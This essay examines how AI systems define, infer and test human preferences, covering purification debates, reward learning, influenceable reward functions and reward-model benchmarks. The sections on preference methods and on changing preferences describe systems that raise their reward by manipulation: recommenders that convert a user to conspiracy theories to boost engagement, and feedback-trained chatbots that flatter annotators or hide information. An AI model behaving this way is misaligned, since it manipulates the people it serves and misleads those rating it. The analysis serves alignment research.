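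Infante and colleagues imagine a man named Joe who goes to a cafeteria and takes either cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and ask whether the display would still affect SuperReasoner's choice.

SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he'd enjoy the cake. But he may find that there is no correct answer to how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth. If so, he can't rank the cake and the fruit by reasoning, though he still feels Joe's pull towards whichever is at the front of the counter. Infante and colleagues find no principle of good reasoning that he would break by following that pull. He could make himself consistent by deciding always to take the fruit, but he would have just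 invented that rule, so it wouldn't be evidence of what Joe wanted all along.

The same could be true of Nora. Suppose she reads when her book is on the bedside table and watches videos when her phone is there. If her reasons don't rank the two options, she may have no hidden preference for us to find, even if an ideally rational Nora would ignore what is on the table.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a consistent self trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists describe the shell in detail but don't explain what mental process would give the inner agent complete and consistent preferences. Slow, deliberate thinking is one candidate, but it may have evolved to help with problems that fast, automatic thinking couldn't solve. If so, there's no reason to expect it to produce consistent preferences by itself.

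When the statistician Leonard Savage first saw the Allais paradox, he made the inconsistent choices himself, although they broke an axiom of his own theory. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered tickets. This reduced both choices to a single question, whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He decided he wouldn't, changed one of his original answers to match, and felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had simply trusted his third answer more than the other two. Someone else could reflect just as carefully and change the other answer.

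They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When two energy companies sell the same product, a customer who chooses the more expensive tariff has presumably misunderstood the prices. The prices provide a standard that doesn't depend on the customer's judgment. No such standard exists for choosing between cake and fruit, or between watching videos and reading.

Beck (2023) defends purification in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, arguing that it doesn't need an inner agent if we understand rationality as structural instead of procedural. Roughly, structural rationality concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and procedural rationality concerns how she reasons. We could then describe preferences that would make Nora coherent without imagining a hidden Nora who already holds them. This answers the complaint about psychology. But Nora could become coherent by caring less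 about reading or by caring less about videos, and coherence alone wouldn't determine which she should do.

In *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. They also don't object to a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The doctor can adjust the answers to fit a consistent model and use that model to decide, as long as nobody claims that it reveals what the patient really preferred.

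### How AI systems establish preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that any reward function fits any behaviour, divides the ways of establishing human preferences into four rough groups, each of which gives a different result for Nora.

One approach, used in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is to assume that people have a true reward function and know what it is. It models a person and a machine as partners who pursue the person's reward, which the machine has to infer from what the person does. Because the machine is trying to learn a reward function that already exists, it has no initial incentive to change it. But if Nora has no such function, or doesn't know it, the machine may infer from the evenings she spends watching videos that she loves them.

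A proxy measure avoids this assumption by treating something observable, such as Nora's answers to questions, as her preference. But a machine rewarded when Nora gives favorable answers gains by influencing what she says, which may be easier than improving her evenings.

Best-fit methods look for the reward function that most closely matches a person under some restriction, such as a fixed level of complexity. The result for Nora depends on the restriction. The remaining approach is to model people's irrationalities explicitly and correct for them. Armstrong thinks an automated version of this is probably the best option, but his own theorem implies that somebody must first decide whether Nora's evenings or her regrets are irrational.

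Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest making that decision by treating apparent irrationality as a sensible use of limited time and attention, and by giving more weight to choices that people made after thinking for longer. This would favour Nora's Sunday reflection over her evening habit. It's a reasonable normative assumption, but someone who thinks people overanalyse their pleasures could reject it.

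Their main objection applies to preferences under any of these definitions. They call preference a thin concept because it leaves out why one option is better. Thick concepts, such as beauty, humour and health, describe a thing as well as evaluate it.

The missing reasons matter when there is a new option. Suppose Nora and her brother both prefer reading to videos, Nora because it calms her before bed and her brother because he learns from it. A system that has only their rankings has no basis for treating them differently. But if both are offered a soothing audiobook of a story they know by heart, Nora may be delighted and her brother bored.

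An engineer could reply by adding features such as "calming" and "informative" to the utility function and learning a weight for each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this would help but wouldn't be enough. Some judgments are too complex to treat as simple features. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, a system has to work out what the other person is trying to do. A utility function also requires complete preferences, meaning that a person can compare any two options. Someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may be unable to compare them.

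Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. People evaluate the options by each value separately, combine these evaluations as far as they can, and then act on the resulting ranking, even if it is incomplete. Such a model could record that Nora finds videos funnier and books more absorbing without forcing the two onto one scale. But it would have more parts to learn than a single score, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that choices alone may not provide enough information. They suggest that language models could supply some of the meaning of words like "helpful", because these models have learned how people use such words.

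### When the system changes the preference

So far, the definitions have disagreed about Nora's tastes even though her tastes stayed the same. Her app may also change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Whichever request the assistant follows, it disobeys the other.

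Carroll and colleagues represent a person's current preferences, beliefs and feelings by θ, and write R_θ for the reward function that goes with them. The AI system's actions can change θ. A designer therefore has to decide which version of the person should judge each action. One natural choice is whichever version exists at the time:

$$\text{total} = R_{\theta_1}(a_1) + R_{\theta_2}(a_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(a_H)$$

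Here a_t is the system's action at step t together with its result, θ_t is the person's state of mind at that step, and H is the number of steps the system plans for. The formula adds up how much the person likes each action at the time it happens, and the system aims for the highest total on average.

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so the formula favours converting him. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement implicitly use this formula, because a click records what the user wants at that moment.

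Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent his conversion, but it can cause other harm. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek dreams of becoming a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

They compare eight such objectives, and none of them works well everywhere.

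| Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The person as she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her develop further |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves her development unchanged | Often permits only doing nothing |
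| The person now, with no planning ahead | Still allows influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version she could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

The standard way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles the second row, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore earn better ratings by persuading them that its answer is good, for instance by flattering them or hiding information.

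The last row is the researchers' own proposal. It lets a system influence someone only if every version of that person that could result considers the outcome at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, it requires agreement across conditions, and it has the same drawback. In Bob's case, the original and converted Bob disagree about everything that matters, so the only acceptable policy is to leave him alone.

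Suppose Nora's app destroys her taste for reading, and after a year she happily watches videos all evening. Most people would say the app has harmed her. Now suppose a different app destroys her taste for videos, and after a year she happily reads all evening. The rewards could be the same in both stories, so the formula can't distinguish them. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob. A different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable, so the mathematics alone may not identify the right objective.

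### When a simple definition is enough

A simple definition can still be right for a particular job. The engineers who run Nora's video app need enough servers for nine o'clock, and for this purpose her preference is whatever she'll choose to do, whether she enjoys it or regrets it. A librarian recommending a novel can go by Nora's ratings of earlier novels without asking how much of her evening she should spend reading.

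Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a version of this defence. They think learning a reward function suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale. For a general assistant, they would replace the user's preferences with a standard of what a good assistant does. Bernheim and Rangel also provide some mathematical support for simplicity. They prove that when a person's inconsistencies are small, their rule gives nearly the same results as standard economics, which ignores inconsistencies.

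The defence depends on the task staying narrow. A model may predict well which of two videos Nora will pick, and its designers may have meant it to do only that. But if the app uses the same model to keep her watching, the model also affects whether she reads that evening, and her choice between two videos doesn't show whether she would rather put the phone down.

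## Testing a preference model without ground truth

Suppose the company behind Nora's app trains a model on her past evenings and hides 100 of her choices from it. If the model gets 85 of them right, it is good at predicting what Nora picks. But treating this result as a measure of her preferences assumes that she wants what she picks. Other common tests use different standards, each with its own limitation.

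| Test | What counts as the right answer | How a poor model or method can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Predict choices the model hasn't seen | The person's next choice | She regrets her choices, and the model predicts them anyway |
| Ask the same question again | Her earlier answer | She makes the same mistake both times |
| Compare two methods | The other method's result | Both methods have the same bias |
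| Recover a simulated person's utilities | Utilities the researchers wrote | Real people don't answer the way the simulation does |
| Ask her whether she endorses the result | Her judgment at that moment | The system has talked her into it |

### What each test takes as its standard

Health economists often use the first two tests. *Preferences of women for maternal healthcare services in low-income and middle-income countries*, a review of discrete choice experiments, describes studies that set aside one choice, the same for every respondent, and checked whether the fitted model predicted it. Other studies repeated a choice and counted how often respondents gave the same answer. Ellis and Huang also scored their agents against people's later choices.

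Repeating a question measures how stable the answers are, but stable answers can easily be wrong. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, since revised) used Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate 200 people based on interviews with them. The table shows how often each person and each simulation gave the same answer twice.

| Questions | People, two weeks apart | Simulations, run twice |
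|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 80% | 96% |
| Personality test | 58% | 92% |
| Economic games | 53% | 89% |

If stability were the standard, the simulations would be better than the people they simulate.

When two methods give different results, comparing them doesn't show which is wrong, or whether either is. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* measured attitudes to ambiguity, where the odds are vague, and to conflict, where sources disagree about the odds. When participants chose between the two, 68% preferred ambiguity. When they named the sure amount they valued as much as each gamble, the averages were nearly equal, at 28.7 for ambiguity and 27.3 for conflict. Both results could be correct if the majority's preference was weak and the minority's was strong.

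Researchers who test a preference model on simulated people know the ground truth, because they wrote the simulated people's utilities themselves. In RLHF, they often use a large "gold" reward model as the simulated person. Fang and colleagues used one called UltraRM-13b to score the answers that their own reward models rated highly. A good result shows that UltraRM-13b also rates those answers highly.

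Asking for endorsement comes closest to what many people mean by success, but Nora's answer may change between nine o'clock and breakfast.

### The limit set by inconsistency

No model can predict all of an inconsistent person's choices. Suppose Nora compares the same pair of videos repeatedly and gives her usual answer 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. Any two of her answers match 82% of the time, because she gives her usual answer both times with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the other answer both times with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A model that always predicts her usual answer is right 90% of the time, and no model can do better, because her departures from it are unpredictable.

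If q is how often she gives her usual answer and a is how often two sittings agree, then

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

A model can therefore match a person more often than she matches herself. This affects how we read a popular statistic, which divides a model's accuracy by people's own consistency. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports that when over 2,000 Americans repeated 17 tasks, their answers matched their earlier ones with an average accuracy of about 82%. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), simulations of these people reached 71.7%, or about 88% of the human figure. That sounds like 12% short of perfect. But in Nora's case, a perfect model would score 90/82, or 110%. (The exact figure would differ for *Twin-2K-500*, which also scores numerical answers by how close they are.)

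An automated judge can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, the judge agreed with individual annotators 72.4% of the time, while annotators who saw the same pair agreed with each other 59.1% of the time. The judge could do this without being better than the annotators at judging quality. If it tends to pick the more popular option, it will match a typical annotator more often than another annotator would.

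The formula for q also assumes that Nora is equally reliable on every question. Suppose instead that she always gives the same answer to half the questions and tosses a coin for the rest. Two sittings then agree 75% of the time, and the best possible model is also right 75% of the time, although the formula gives 85%. In general, the true limit on a model's accuracy lies between the agreement rate and the formula's answer. Narrowing this range takes at least four sittings.

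### Studies that repeated the question

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) examined whether people like chatbot answers that draw on personal information. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair used facts about them. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

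If we treat these judgments as two-way choices, the best possible model would predict 68% to 80% of them correctly. With so few people and comparisons, the 68% could easily be ten points too high or too low. Because the "slightly better" judgments were unstable, the researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" ones, where its accuracy was 72.8%. This made the data cleaner, but a company using the model would also face the close calls that the test left out.

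*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, also found that people change their answers. It asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order each time. On average, people departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

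This puts q between 80% and 94%, so a person would give the same answer in two sittings between 68% and 89% of the time. The low end matches the ten-person study. These figures slightly overstate people's consistency, because each person's most common answer is identified from the same few responses used to measure how often they give it. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would seem to give their usual answer 66% of the time, on average.

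Other studies report similar or lower rates. People repeated 76% of their choices in *Ambiguity preferences for health* and 70.8% in *Experience and rationality under risk*. Both studies repeated questions on which people were close to indifferent, and those are the hardest to answer consistently. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, where respondents could also decline both options, only 57.9% of choices stayed the same. There is therefore no single rate of human consistency, and a researcher can raise the rate by asking easier questions.

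The calculation also treats every departure from the usual answer as a slip, but some people may have changed their minds. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model for each person, and the models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. In the least stable group, models trained on one session also tended to make more errors the further ahead they predicted. Independent slips wouldn't cause that increase, because they would lower accuracy equally on every later day.

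Other participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Their later answers deserve more weight in the first case and less in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone, and suggest also asking people for their reasons.

### Choosing among the assignments

Rusak and colleagues used a language model to turn written job preferences into utilities. They asked 781 online workers to describe the paid tasks they liked and disliked, as if advising a friend who would choose tasks for them. The workers then ranked 50 tasks that differed in content, length and pay, so that the utilities could be checked against their rankings.

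Most of the rankings, though an obvious standard, were unfinished. Each list started in random order, and people typically moved their favourites to the top and left much of the rest alone. Sorting a random list of 50 takes about 39 moves on average, but the participants' final lists were only about 19 moves from where they had started. Many teams of MBA students also left their lists partly unsorted, even when ranking 31 companies to determine their project for a whole semester.

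The language model's utilities matched the rankings much better than chance, especially for people who had moved more tasks. Rusak and colleagues infer that the unfinished rankings probably made the model look less accurate than it was. But people who take care over a ranking may also write more informative descriptions, which would produce the same pattern.

The researchers therefore let people judge the results. They simulated markets of 50 workers in which each task could go to only one person, and assigned the tasks in three ways:

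- **Taking turns.** Workers went in random order, and each got the highest task still available on their own ranking.
- **A single application.** Each worker had named one task, and a random draw decided who got it if several had named the same one.
- **An artificial market.** Workers received equal budgets to spend on chances of getting tasks, and the language model's utilities determined what they bought.

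Two days later, 704 of the workers returned and chose among the tasks the three methods had assigned them, without knowing which method had produced which. Where workers' preferences differed widely, about 45% chose the task from their single application and about 35% the one from taking turns. Where many people wanted the same tasks, the language model's share rose substantially, but taking turns, a simpler method based on people's own rankings, came first. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result when it says that participants in these crowded markets preferred the language model's matches to simpler alternatives.

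The follow-up fixed the original problem, because comparing three tasks takes far less effort than sorting 50. It also avoided the circularity of a separate test, in which the researchers had scored the assignments by the language model's own utilities. That scoring favours a method that uses those utilities to assign tasks.

But the follow-up assumed that what people chose two days later was what they wanted. It also changed the assignment method and the preference data at the same time. Taking turns used people's rankings and the artificial market used the language model's utilities, so either difference could explain why a task won. Running the same method on both kinds of data would have separated the two effects.

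Most of the choices were also too easy to test the unsorted part of the rankings. Even in the crowded markets, 67% of participants could choose at least one task from their own top ten. Rusak and colleagues acknowledge that a language model might help most in the middle of the list, where people's rankings were least complete, and that their follow-up rarely tested that part.

### What reward model benchmarks measure

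Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines as agreement with a ground-truth reward about which of two answers is better. Nobody has that reward, so a benchmark must use labels in its place.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly labels answers by correctness. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would get 25%. A program checks whether an answer obeyed an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u", and two language models have to agree that a factual answer is accurate. Malik and colleagues chose this approach partly because human preferences are subjective. Other benchmarks measure agreement with human votes, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists more specialised ones for long answers, images and individual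 users' criteria.

Lambert calls this kind of accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". The reward model stands in for people's judgment, and the benchmark stands in for how well the reward model will work in training.

The second proxy works better for some uses of a reward model than for others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to each prompt. Benchmark scores predicted the quality of the picks very well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train chatbots by reinforcement learning. Reward models with very low scores tended to produce poor chatbots, but those that scored anywhere from 50 to 68 produced about equally good ones. Some high scorers also produced poor chatbots, mainly when the reward model had been built from a different language model than the chatbot.

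Results from 2026 are less encouraging. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two reward models with nearly identical scores on three benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 |
| Chatbot trained with it | Kept improving | Got much worse |

Across all the reward models tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained chatbot's performance. A stricter score, which also required the reward model to give the right reasons, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The improvement is large, but it comes from a small number of reward models, including the researchers' own, and the researchers used another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge which reasons were right. They measured performance mainly with tests of mathematics, science, coding and general helpfulness, so even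 a perfect correlation wouldn't show that users got what they wanted.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after they adjusted the measure of accuracy to ignore errors unlikely to do harm. They explain this with an example in which the best answer deserves a score of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. If the language model starts out giving the mediocre answer far more often than the best one, training on these correct scores can leave it stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 gets the language model to the best answer sooner, although a benchmark would count that score as an error.

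Training a chatbot with a reward model can also expose errors that a benchmark misses. A reward model that picks among existing answers can only choose from what the chatbot already writes, but training pushes the chatbot towards whatever the reward model overrates. Fang and colleagues found that three kinds of reward model were about equally good at picking answers, but two of them quickly led to worse answers when used for training. Accuracy also may not reveal damage to the data, as in Wu's experiment with reversed labels.

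Predicting individual preferences seems harder still. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models follow a particular user's criteria. It predicted how reward models would rank in use better than two rival benchmarks, but the correlation between its rankings and those in use was only 0.26 when the models picked answers and 0.37 when they were used for training. In all these studies, "performance" means a score from other tests, another reward model or an AI judge. Shang and colleagues, for example, used the reward model ArmoRM as ground truth.

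### Lessons from the thermometer

Temperature once had no independent standard either. Eighteenth-century thermometers used mercury, alcohol or air, and these gave different readings between the freezing and boiling points of water, even when they agreed at both points. To find out which fluid expanded evenly as it warmed, physicists needed to know the true temperature, which required a thermometer they could already trust.

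In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists developed thermometers without a known standard to check them against. They started with sensations of hot and cold, which were reliable enough to show that the early instruments rose when things got warmer. They could then use the instruments to correct the sensations. For example, lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water, but a thermometer gives one reading.

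In the 1840s the physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different pressures gave nearly the same readings. This gave him a reason to prefer air thermometers without knowing the true temperature.

Researchers can test methods of eliciting preferences in the same way. If a method's results depend on the wording of a question or on an unrelated number, it fails a test like Regnault's. Ghafouri and colleagues' checks on annotators are a rough version of such a test. Lipman and colleagues went further and corrected the standard gamble and the time trade-off for known biases, which brought the two methods' results much closer together. They didn't need to know the true value of a year in poor health to see that the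 uncorrected methods couldn't both be right. So the lack of ground truth is no reason to treat all methods as equally good.

But preferences lack some of what made this work for temperature. Thermometers anywhere could share a scale because water freezes at the same temperature everywhere (at a given pressure), whereas utility scales have no fixed point that people share.

Asking people about a preference can also change it. Researchers could detect this effect by asking a random half of users how much sarcasm they want in their feeds, then checking whether the two halves later behave differently. But if they did, the researchers still wouldn't know which half's behaviour to treat as the standard.

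The rival definitions are a bigger obstacle. When mercury and air thermometers disagreed, at least one was wrong, because both were supposed to measure the same quantity. Nora's choices, her enjoyment and her considered judgment are different quantities, so they needn't agree.

Physicists faced a similar problem with heat. In the eighteenth century Joseph Black showed that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer, so heat and temperature had to be different things. Researchers could likewise replace the vague notion of preference with several precise ones, and measure each better by comparing methods that aim at the same thing. This seems achievable, and it would make predictions of Nora's choices and records of her enjoyment more reliable. But unlike an engineer, who can learn from physics whether heat or temperature matters for melting ice, the company cannot learn from any measurement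 whether its app should serve Nora's choices, her enjoyment or her judgment.
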